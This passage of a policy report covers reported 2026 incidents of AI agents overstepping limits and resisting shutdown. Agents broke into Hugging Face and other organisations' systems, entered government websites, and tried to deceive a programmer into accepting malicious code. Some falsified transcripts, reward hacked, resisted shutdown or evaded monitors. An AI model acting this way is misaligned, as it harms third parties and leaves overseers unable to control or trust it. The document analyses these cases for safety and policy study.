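Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear policy review of 2018 left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore decide to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. There may also be too many targets. According to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Delaney mentions one nuclear option, an explosion high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse could damage power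 grids and computers across a continent. This might set AI back by years, but it could itself be catastrophic.

The historical evidence on preventive attacks, which aim to stop a rival from becoming stronger, is mixed. Israel destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. In the early 1960s American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first bomb test, but decided against it. China was far weaker then than it is now.

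*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines what might lead a state to go to war over AGI, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival. Discussing a later version of the paper, the newsletter Import AI answered its question about whether the race makes war more likely with "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". It described a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, since leaders who don't understand how powerful AI might become can't prepare for it, but leaders who do may be more willing to attack.

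Rendall and colleagues note that politicians are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them less likely to start a war over it but also less likely to worry about losing control of their own system. Warning a government that superintelligence is a real possibility could therefore make it more careful with its own system, but also more likely to start a war.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking the other over work that looks harmless. But they think that if either could see the other's AI improving itself rapidly, it might risk nuclear war, as President Kennedy did over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect attitudes to change, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

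Delaney estimates the chance that a Chinese attack would lead the United States to back down. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he puts the chance that China would attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months at 60%. If it did, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%.

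These are one person's guesses. The result would be 39% if each were ten percentage points higher and 15% if each were ten points lower. The calculation is still useful because it separates questions that people tend to treat as one. For example, someone can think that China would be terrified of an American superintelligence and still doubt that it would attack.

### Bargaining, or riding it out

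If the United States backed down, it would probably want something in return. Delaney expects that a China worried enough to attack would also be willing to limit its own AI, which would make a joint slowdown easier for American leaders to accept. Hendrycks and Khoja see this kind of agreement as the main attraction of MAIM. States rarely volunteer for inspections, but they might prefer them to constant sabotage. Any such deal would need good verification, because each side would fear that the other was secretly racing ahead.

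The United States could also refuse to bargain. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which it threatens massive retaliation for any attack, protects its data centres, and deliberately makes its progress hard for China to judge. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than relying on MAIM without clear red lines. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a more modest strategy in which the United States concentrates on surviving whatever happens, by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. This doesn't depend on anyone winning or stopping the race, but it would be little help against a superintelligence that could defeat every defence.

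### Three ways to lose a race

Rendall and colleagues published their paper in October 2026, after a summer in which several AI agents broke rules meant to restrain them. They argue that an American race for superintelligence would carry three risks: that another country overtakes the United States, that the race leads to war, and that nobody controls the result. Their account of how war might start is broader than most of the debate about MAIM, which concerns deliberate attacks.

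Countries can count one another's missiles and aircraft, but they have no good way to compare AI systems. Two governments might therefore each expect to win a war, and one might be wrong because its rival had secretly hacked its computers beforehand. A race would also encourage armies to automate more of their work, which leaves people less time to think in a crisis. A weaker nuclear state that feared losing its weapons in a surprise attack might even let a machine decide when to launch. The Soviet Union built a system known as "dead hand" to help ensure retaliation if its leaders were killed. These dangers are greater because China claims Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

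The paper describes loss of control as potentially the worst of the three risks, because people might be able to recover from a rival's victory or even a war. It is also the hardest to assess. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, but such surveys measure opinion about systems that don't yet exist. The paper's case against racing doesn't depend entirely on this risk, since someone who thinks alignment will be easy still has to worry about being overtaken and about war.

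Rendall and colleagues argue that countries should share what they learn about alignment, since no state benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. The United States did something like this in the Cold War, when it gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing would be harder for a secret project, because disclosing its best safety methods might reveal how its system works.

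### Does secrecy calm a rival or alarm it?

A secret project can't provoke rival states unless they find out about it. If China is not racing now, as Rendall and colleagues believe, a secret American programme might be less likely to prompt it to start than a public one named after the Manhattan Project.

If a rival discovers that the United States has hidden a project, it may conclude that the purpose is worse than anything the Americans admit to. Suppose, hypothetically, that a rival has a 10% chance of attacking an open project and a 30% chance of attacking a secret one if it discovers it. With a 40% chance of discovery, the overall chance of an attack on the secret project is 12%, but with a 20% chance of discovery it falls to 6%. Secrecy is therefore safer only if it is likely to last, and a project large enough to frighten China would be among the hardest to hide.

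Late discovery would be especially dangerous. A rival that learns of a project weeks before completion may think that bombing is the only option left, whereas discovery in the first year would give it time to complain, spy, try minor sabotage and negotiate.

Secrecy also creates suspicion where there is no project. If the United States became very good at hiding data centres, Chinese intelligence would no longer be much reassured by finding none, and American denials would sound the same whether they were true or false. China might then race against a programme that didn't exist.

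A government could avoid some of these problems by hiding the model weights but not the project's existence or purpose. Hiding the weights makes theft harder and need not alarm rivals much, but a government cannot reassure rivals while keeping the project's existence or purpose secret. Aschenbrenner's version, with a public organisation and secret research, would avoid the shock of discovery, but China would still have to guess how close the project was to superintelligence.

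## What evidence is there that AI systems act outside their operators' control?

In 2026, AI agents broke into several organisations' computers and tried to trick real people into running malicious code, although nobody had asked them to attack those targets. In separate tests, some models continued a task after being told to stop. People regained control in every case described here, but the developers hadn't intended the behaviour and took days to months to notice it.

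### How training can produce unwanted behaviour

AI companies train agents partly by trial and error. An agent attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The score is only a proxy for what the developers want, so an agent can score well without doing what they intended, which researchers call reward hacking. In an early case, an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a newer case, in which an agent asked to recreate a software package obtained the original, copied it and received a high score.

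Impossible tasks make the problem worse. An honest attempt at one always scores zero, so training can reward only cheating unless developers also give credit to an agent that reports the broken task or stops safely. OpenAI says it is now giving such credit more often.

An AI system can learn the wrong goal even when its training score is accurate. Langosco di Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Heading for the coin and heading for the end had earned the same score during training, so training did not favour either. OpenAI thinks something similar happened to its agents. It had trained some of them to work in teams with a messaging tool, and agents without the tool began finding other ways to send messages.

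There is also an argument that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, because an agent that is off can't pursue it. Suppose an agent values staying on at U and being off at P, and can lower the chance of shutdown from g to f by interfering with the switch. Its expected gain from interfering is

(g − f)(U − P),

which is positive whenever it expects to do better by staying on. If U is 10, P is 4 and interfering cuts the chance of shutdown from 50% to 10%, the gain is 0.4 × 6, or 2.4. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general version of this in 2024. His proof assumes that the agent doesn't mind interfering with the switch. In the example, an agent that training had made averse to interfering, at a cost to it of more than 2.4, would leave the switch alone.

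Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, adds that an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want. He also points out that an agent that resists shutdown during ordinary work might not resist when carrying on would cause a catastrophe, because a catastrophe would ruin many goals. These are good objections to the claim that dangerous resistance is almost inevitable, but they don't show that it is unlikely. How likely it is depends on the goals that training produces.

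### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack. In each task, an agent had to exploit a software flaw and retrieve hidden data. OpenAI reduced the agents' safeguards to measure what they could do, but the agents were not supposed to have any contact with each other or the internet. By 8 July some had found ways to communicate with each other and reach the internet.

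METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, carried out an investigation at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack began on 11 July, and the agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained some private data.

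METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. Most had already obtained the hidden data by cheating, but some had read online that the scoring program would also check how they got it. OpenAI had never included that check, so the attack didn't improve the agents' scores. Impossible tasks seem to have contributed too. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

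The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and some noted that Hugging Face was outside their task. One hesitated for this reason, then carried on after another agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part. A few good test runs are therefore weak evidence of how hundreds of agents will behave together.

An OpenAI team had seen early signs of the messages and the internet access in late May. In early July the agents caused an outage, and security staff rebuilt the affected service. The rebuild happened to erase the messages, but the people in charge didn't understand why the messages mattered, and testing resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. An alert led OpenAI to the agents on 19 July, the day they gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI stopped the tests, locked away the weights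 of the main model involved and delayed some of its largest training runs.

OpenAI argues that its normal safeguards would have made a great difference. It says the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. It also says its monitor, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but the monitor wasn't running on these tests. The estimate for the monitor may be generous, because it is for the version in use in August, when OpenAI already knew what to look for. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, which is a problem for any safeguard that relies on those records.

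The outside investigation had limits. The three investigators spent six days on site, and OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR wrote that OpenAI had made no removals important to the report's conclusions other than those it disclosed. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, and it relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read the transcripts. According to The Decoder, METR has since argued that a thorough investigation would need much more, including the ability to rerun the models, interview staff and search the training data.

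### Were the tests to blame?

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own hacking test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor had left the connection open. In the worst case, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another, Mythos 5 published malicious code that ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) reports that the breaches led to a temporary halt in training.

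Anthropic considers this closer to an operational mistake than an alignment failure. That seems fair for much of what happened, since a human tester given the same false briefing might have attacked the same systems. It is less convincing for Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, which wrote in all four of its runs that the target was real and continued anyway. The newest model stopped once it reached the same conclusion, although Anthropic cautions that three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better.

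The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test (*Incident Report*, 2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent invented several people and used them to press a real programmer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The programmer refused. AISI's security staff noticed odd traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and ended every run within an hour. They found no evidence of real-world harm.

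These figures imply that Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. That rate can't be generalised, partly because some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind. AISI had also allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task without going out of bounds. But agents also misbehaved when they had the instructions they needed, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone. AISI isn't sure how far the agents treated the people they contacted as part of a fictional exercise. A second testing organisation reported further cases on the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

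The incidents on government websites are harder to blame on hacking tests. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that in June an OpenAI agent had entered a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, without permission and got around its access limits. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*, OpenAI told his government only on 10 September and said it had found no sign that the agent reached patient records.

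Huamani and Burke (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that OpenAI disclosed unexpected activity on American government sites on 25 September. Its agents had collected public information from two sites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. Another agent had used login details it found online to reach Census Bureau data. The data were neither classified nor sensitive, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites*. Transluce, an AI research laboratory, found that an agent apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site.

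None of the American cases is known to have exposed private information. They matter because the agents were often only trying to answer research questions, and some turned to forbidden methods when the usual ones failed (Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up*). The agents were still in training or evaluation, so these cases don't show what happens when ordinary customers use them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted the company had been slower to disclose some incidents than it would have liked (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*).

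### Do models obey an order to stop?

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran the best-known shutdown tests, starting in 2025. It gave 13 models a list of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would trigger a script that shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction cut its rate to 2%.

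Critics think the models were mostly confused about which instruction to follow. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance to shutdown in three models by explaining exactly how to comply. It also disappeared when they told the models that shutdown meant deletion and replacement by a better system, though a survival instinct would be expected to increase it. An independent rerun published by BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety courses, reproduced the resistance in one OpenAI model and then got full compliance in 100 runs with clearer instructions.

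In February 2026 Palisade Research reported that a robot controlled by a language model had resisted shutdown. Explicit instructions reduced this resistance in simulated trials but didn't eliminate it. Researchers at two University of California campuses also found that seven models would disobey instructions in order to prevent another model from being shut down, as Fortune (2026) reported.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, ran a much larger test on seven newer models. They inserted requests to stop into recordings of programming work and looked at each model's next response. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from an authorised operator. In 63,000 trials they failed to comply between 0.8% and 3.6% of the time, depending on the set of tasks. The researchers also tried requests that the models couldn't verify, and planted fake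 requests in files that the models had to read. These are the results for one set of tasks, which involved working at a command line:

| Model | Didn't stop, request verifiable | Didn't stop, request not verifiable | Stopped for a planted fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
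| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A model that obeys its real operators is often easy for an impostor to stop if it can't check who sent a request. This would be a serious weakness in a military system, where an enemy might hide a fake order in a captured document. Verification helps a lot but doesn't prevent every failure. In the tests built from real programmers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models' output gave finishing the work first as the reason for not complying.

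The test could overstate or understate the risk. The researchers blocked the models' commands, so the test did not show whether a model would have kept itself running for long. Most of the transcripts were also easy to recognise as tests, and a model might behave better when it recognises one. The test also could not detect an agent that stopped its operator from sending the request.

A model can't keep itself running just by refusing to stop. The legal analysis *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that a model only produces output, which has no effect until the program running the model acts on it. Whoever controls that program can still halt the system. Resistance is therefore most dangerous when an agent has permission to change the program or the machine it runs on, or when its operators rely on it to shut itself down.

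### How far is this from permanent loss of control?

The Hugging Face break-in was arguably a loss of control under the European Union's code, but not under the International AI Safety Report's definition, because OpenAI could regain control by stopping the runs. On Stix and colleagues' scale, it looks like a deviation, because nobody has reported damage close to $1.4 billion.

Operators would lose control permanently only if a system kept running despite their efforts to stop it, perhaps by copying its weights to computers they couldn't reach and staying hidden there. Anthropic found no case of Claude copying itself to outside computers, and OpenAI's agents depended on machines that OpenAI could turn off. The worst outcome that Rendall and colleagues describe involves systems far more intelligent than people. The July agents were skilled hackers, but they got in each other's way and spent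 days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist.

Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and AISI concluded that its agents had acted to complete their task. These findings fit reward hacking and stubborn persistence much better than a drive to survive. They are only partly reassuring, because a more capable agent could do far more damage in pursuit of an assigned task, and might avoid shutdown if that helped it finish. One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that might be the last.

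### What carries over to classified networks?

OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents misbehaved in 2026, have both had agreements to supply models for classified work. There is no public sign that the Pentagon has the unreleased model that led the attack on Hugging Face. But GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part, and classified versions of commercial models presumably share much of their training with the public versions.

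How much this matters depends on what the models do there, which outsiders don't know. A model that only summarises cables has little opportunity to cause trouble. An agent told to break into a foreign network would work in conditions much closer to those of the July tests, with a difficult target, few refusals and a long time to keep trying. On a classified network, a misbehaving agent would find it harder to reach outsiders but might still reach other secret systems.

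Outsiders also don't know which actions these agents may take without approval, or who reads their records. Military staff would have to spot any problem themselves, at least with Claude Gov. OpenAI had full access to its own agents and still took weeks to recognise what the early signs meant.

None of the incidents described here took place on a classified system. The closest is suspicious activity on websites associated with the US Navy, but Transluce could not trace that activity to OpenAI. An agency could classify its report of an incident on a classified system, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence that none have happened.

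## Does secrecy make loss of control more likely?

Secrecy can lower the chance that anyone notices a misaligned AI system in time, though it doesn't cause the misalignment. It can also keep the system away from thieves who would run it without precautions. The effect on risk therefore depends largely on what a programme hides and from whom. Most of the evidence comes from private companies, because outsiders can't study classified projects.

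### How a dangerous system could pass for a safe one

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In the group's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he argues that a secret AGI project would most likely end with a misaligned system that its leaders believe is safe. He defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive job, a stricter definition than most.

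He guesses that a new ability typically exists inside a company for three to nine months before the public hears of it. He expects a company with AGI to stay quiet for longer, because its leaders would fear a public backlash, rivals speeding up and an order to stop. Staying quiet would also get easier, since the AI could do much of the research and fewer people would need to know.

The leaders would probably tell the White House, even if their intentions were bad. Kokotajlo reasons that a president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who was already involved would see the whistleblower as a traitor.

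That leaves a few dozen people to work out whether the system is aligned, and a similarly small group of executives and officials to decide which worries to take seriously. They would hesitate to consult outside experts, because any of them might leak. Yet some of the questions they faced would be very hard, such as whether the system is only pretending to have the goals its makers wanted, or whether to spend time and money on a redesign that might let people read the system's thoughts but would make it less capable. People who have already approved a system also have a motive to believe that it is safe.

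Kokotajlo then separates ordinary faults from faults that lead a system to stop people from noticing or fixing them. A project can survive many ordinary faults, but one of the second kind could be catastrophic if the system is more capable than its makers and has wide access to their computers. He expects hurried, largely automated research to produce at least a few faults of the second kind.

He also gives rough percentages for different kinds of misalignment, which he says he would offer only if forced. They are hard to interpret because he gives seven percentages for six outcomes, and they add up to 95%. If the last figure, 15%, is for a fully aligned system, as the order suggests, he thinks some kind of misalignment is much more likely. He counts a system that does exactly what its selfish or reckless makers wanted as misaligned, which many people wouldn't. These are one author's guesses,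 and nobody can check them.

### Which steps have evidence behind them?

There is good evidence that companies keep their best models to themselves for a while. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, none of them named in public summaries. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reported that insiders were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly answered the question expected companies to keep models internal if they can do AI research, and only 20% expected public release.

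The gap may also grow. Patel (2026) points out in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that a public release requires safeguards, legal work and product design, which slow down a company trying to automate its own research.

The best evidence about small groups of reviewers comes from Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's 2026 report on the risk of losing control of AI inside four companies. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) recalls that, because the companies could redact what they had told METR, only a "tiny silo" of METR staff could see and discuss all the information for months. When those staff could talk to more of their peers, they heard a whole set of considerations they had missed. This is one participant's account, and her job depends on getting access, but it describes the effect that Kokotajlo predicts.

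The number of reviewers might matter. If each reviewer has a 2% chance of spotting a particular flaw, thirty independent reviewers have about a 45% chance of finding it (1 − 0.98³⁰), and 300 would almost certainly find it. But people who share an office, a boss and a set of assumptions tend to miss the same things. If the thirty were only as good as five independent reviewers, their chance would be about 10%. A project could therefore gain more from a few reviewers who think differently than from many who think alike.

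In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it suspected of leaking information about its model designs to an outside researcher. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns, while the researchers deny sharing any secrets. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, they had been urging the company to avoid designs that hide more of a model's reasoning. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. Outsiders can't tell whose account is right. Even if OpenAI's is, staff who are unsure which conversations count as leaks may say nothing.

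The last step, in which a very capable system fools everyone, has the least evidence because nobody is known to have built such a system. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* says some insiders who spoke to Axios described models that gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. That is a milder version of the same problem, and somebody noticed it in those cases.

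### Why Kokotajlo changed his mind

Kokotajlo used to favour secrecy. He thought that announcing progress towards AGI would start an intense race, and that whoever cut the most corners would win. He now believes that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that China's spies would learn of an American project even if the American public didn't. He also says he underestimated the danger of a few people holding too much power and thought too simplistically about openness. A company can tell people what its system can do without giving them the weights.

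His claim about rivals is probably the weakest part of his argument. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, and if they are right, an announcement might start a race. The race models also don't show whether openness between rivals generally helps.

He proposes that company heads publicly promise not to develop AGI in secret, and that voluntary commitments and regulations make the promise hard to break:

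- Once its models reached certain benchmark scores, a company would publish its best internal results on all the abilities of interest.
- At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model still in use inside the company.
- The company would publish a safety case, a written argument with evidence that its systems don't endanger the public, and keep it up to date. Employees could criticise it publicly without asking permission.

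Kokotajlo admits that dangerous people would learn some things sooner, and he is less sure of these measures than of the problem. The same few leaders would still make the decisions, but many more people could argue with them.

Patel suggests a simpler rule, under which a company couldn't use a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use it for 90 days. If a model is too dangerous for customers, he argues, it is far too dangerous to build the next one. This argument is convincing if the worry is that the model deceives people, but less so if the worry is misuse, because millions of strangers can try to misuse a public model, while the users of an internal one are mostly vetted staff. The rule would forbid a classified project that never released its models from using them to build better ones.

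### Systems that their operators can't explain

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House lawyer, calls the use of AI by security agencies a "double black box" because the agencies work in secret and use systems whose reasoning is hard to follow. In the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from her 2025 book, she explains how this affects the people who are supposed to keep agencies within the law.

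An agency lawyer can ask an official why he chose a target, but she will find it harder to learn which factors influenced a model's choice, or whether the government lawfully obtained the data that a contractor trained it on. The office that oversees American intelligence once misunderstood how the NSA's surveillance tools worked, even though that technology was simpler, and so misdescribed them to the secret court that supervises such surveillance.

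Courts rarely hear cases about secret operations, and judges tend to defer to the government when they do. Members of Congress often struggle to get access to secret programmes and then to understand the technical ones. Officials inside the agencies may not understand them much better, since many told a national commission that they didn't grasp basic AI concepts. Deeks worries that the few people able to judge a system will fall into groupthink.

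She also describes a "double unaccountability" problem. When an American drone strike kills civilians, secrecy can make it hard for outsiders to learn whether the Pentagon or the CIA carried it out. If an AI system contributed to the mistake, it may also be unclear whether to blame the developer, the people who trained it or the operators. Her main concern is whether agencies act lawfully and competently, but the problem also affects control, because an agency that can't trace an error will have trouble preventing the next one.

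Some current models are easier to follow than this suggests because they write out their reasoning as they work, but that advantage may not last. Mills described OpenAI's new Astra model as excellent at avoiding monitoring in *AI models are becoming unknowable* (September 2026).

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, raised a related objection to the Biden-era memorandum on AI and national security. Companies already sell systems that influence who gets a job, a home or insurance, often without the knowledge of the people affected. The EFF fears the state will argue that the training data for such systems must be classified and that companies must by law keep their algorithms secret. It says it has had to go to court to get even the basic rules of surveillance programmes. The EFF is defending people's right to understand and challenge decisions about them, and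 doesn't discuss loss of control, but the same restrictions would keep out researchers looking for signs of misalignment.

Secrecy has since spread to the government's own safety testing. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House said it had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating AI models but wouldn't disclose its contents or who had seen it. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, sued and obtained 132 pages of records, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The Commerce Department's AI testing centre has also stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press article carried by N+ (*Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*). The government may have good reason to hide test questions, since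 a developer could train a model to pass them, but if it also hides the methods and results, outsiders can't tell whether the tests are any good.

### How secrecy can make a project safer

Even people who want radical openness would keep the weights secret. In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group proposed a deal between the United States and China under which everyone could see nearly all AI research. As Cotra describes it, nobody, including the researchers, would have direct access to the weights.

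Methods can be dangerous too. Publishing a cheap way to train extremely capable models would increase the number of projects that might lose control of one, and nobody could take it back. Spies are probably interested in more than weights. Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage* that in October 2026 prosecutors accused a Saudi engineer at OpenAI of hiding a sophisticated recording device in an office used for confidential meetings. If the allegation is true, whoever wanted the recordings was after plans and conversations.

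There is also a case for keeping some safety work secret. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, warn that details of a company's safeguards could help adversaries, or misaligned models, evade them. A model that has read how its monitor works can fool that monitor more easily. They add that a company could alarm its rivals by revealing that it had moved a lot of computing power to internal research. They propose that companies publish summaries and give the details to regulators and trusted outsiders.

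Secrecy might make it easier to pause AI development. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, a concession he would have found much harder to make in public. The head of a classified project could likewise suspend a training run without admitting a setback to voters or rivals. But the same person could also ignore a warning without anyone finding out, so this benefit depends on the leader already wanting to be careful.

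A secret project can have more than a few dozen reviewers. Millions of Americans hold security clearances, and the two laboratories that design the country's nuclear weapons check each other's work in secret. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) warns about companies using powerful models out of public view, but it recommends sharing the key safety information with cleared staff and government agencies rather than with everyone.

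Confidential review can work. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. He needed access to the systems to do this, but the public didn't. However, a classified project's leaders could choose their own reviewers, and compartmentalisation might stop those reviewers from sharing findings with each other. Cotra's colleagues also had confidential access, and still missed things until they could talk more widely.

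Private companies have many of the same faults. Anthropic has agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" but told its own employees not to share model architectures with them, and OpenAI redacted some of METR's findings, as Hindustan Times reports. The main difference is that someone who reveals classified information risks prison, while an employee who reveals a company's secrets usually risks her job and perhaps a lawsuit. More than two dozen people spoke to Axios about unreleased models, and it is hard to imagine so many speaking from inside a classified project.

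### One warning sign in three places

Suppose an engineer finds that an AI agent has changed the code used to train its successor and given its monitor a false explanation. This could be a harmless bug or the start of something very serious.

If she works at a laboratory that follows Kokotajlo's proposals, she can describe the problem publicly the same day. Outside researchers have access to the same model and can try to reproduce the problem. The chief executive still decides whether to stop, but customers, investors and politicians can pressure him. But criminals also learn that the monitor can be fooled, and with 10,000 researchers sending in reports, staff might overlook the one that matters.

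At a private laboratory run much like today's, her team and the company's leaders see the evidence. An outside evaluator may see it too, if the company allows it. California law requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the agent could keep working for up to three months before the next summary is due. She can go to the board. She can also speak to a reporter, though she may lose her job if she does. The chief executive can stop the work, and the board can replace him if he refuses. If the agent attacks another company, the victim may raise the alarm first, as Hugging Face did in July.

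In a classified project, a researcher who finds a problem with a model tells her supervisor and the security office. The team training the successor might not learn of the problem if it works in a different compartment. She may legally be able to contact an inspector or a few members of Congress, but she can't ask a friend at another laboratory whether he has seen anything similar. The project director, the defence secretary or the president could stop the work very quickly, with no shareholders to object. But they might be reluctant to do so if an intelligence report says that China is two months behind.

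In all three places only a few people can stop the work, but the places differ in how many others can find out that it should stop and press for that. If the leaders are competent and cautious, the classified project may do as well as the others, and its isolation from the internet could limit the damage. If the leaders have talked themselves into believing that the system is safe, outsiders have the least chance of correcting them in the classified project. I think hiding weights and the most dangerous methods probably makes loss of control less likely. Hiding a system's capabilities and the evidence that it is safe probably makes loss of control more likely, although the support for this is still a handful of cases from private companies.

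### When the system does obey

A few people could also use an obedient system to take power. Kokotajlo thinks the leaders of a secret AGI project could instruct the AI to help them take over the American government. He also describes smaller temptations, such as asking the AI how to avoid a trial for their reckless decisions and then taking its advice.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI giving his own views, argues in Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) that AI agents wouldn't need to be superintelligent to do much of the spying and paperwork of an authoritarian government. Such governments have always needed many people for this work. In East Germany, about 1% of the population served as informants, in addition to the full-time secret police. AI agents could do much of the work without leaking, blowing the whistle or refusing an illegal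 order.

Barak imagines the leaders of a tax agency staffed by AI ordering investigations of their political enemies. Each AI agent might behave well and still not know why it had been told to investigate a particular person. A human inspector, who goes home and reads the news, might work out the reason. Barak thinks such abuse would be much harder to detect in classified work, and points out that the public might never have learned of the NSA's overreach without Edward Snowden.

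No one has yet carried out a coup this way, and a would-be dictator would still have to deal with soldiers, courts and crowds. But secrecy helps him directly, because his plan depends on other people not knowing about it. Few of the ways that secrecy reduces the risk of losing control also reduce the risk of a coup. Hiding the weights from foreign spies, for example, does not prevent a coup by people who already have them.

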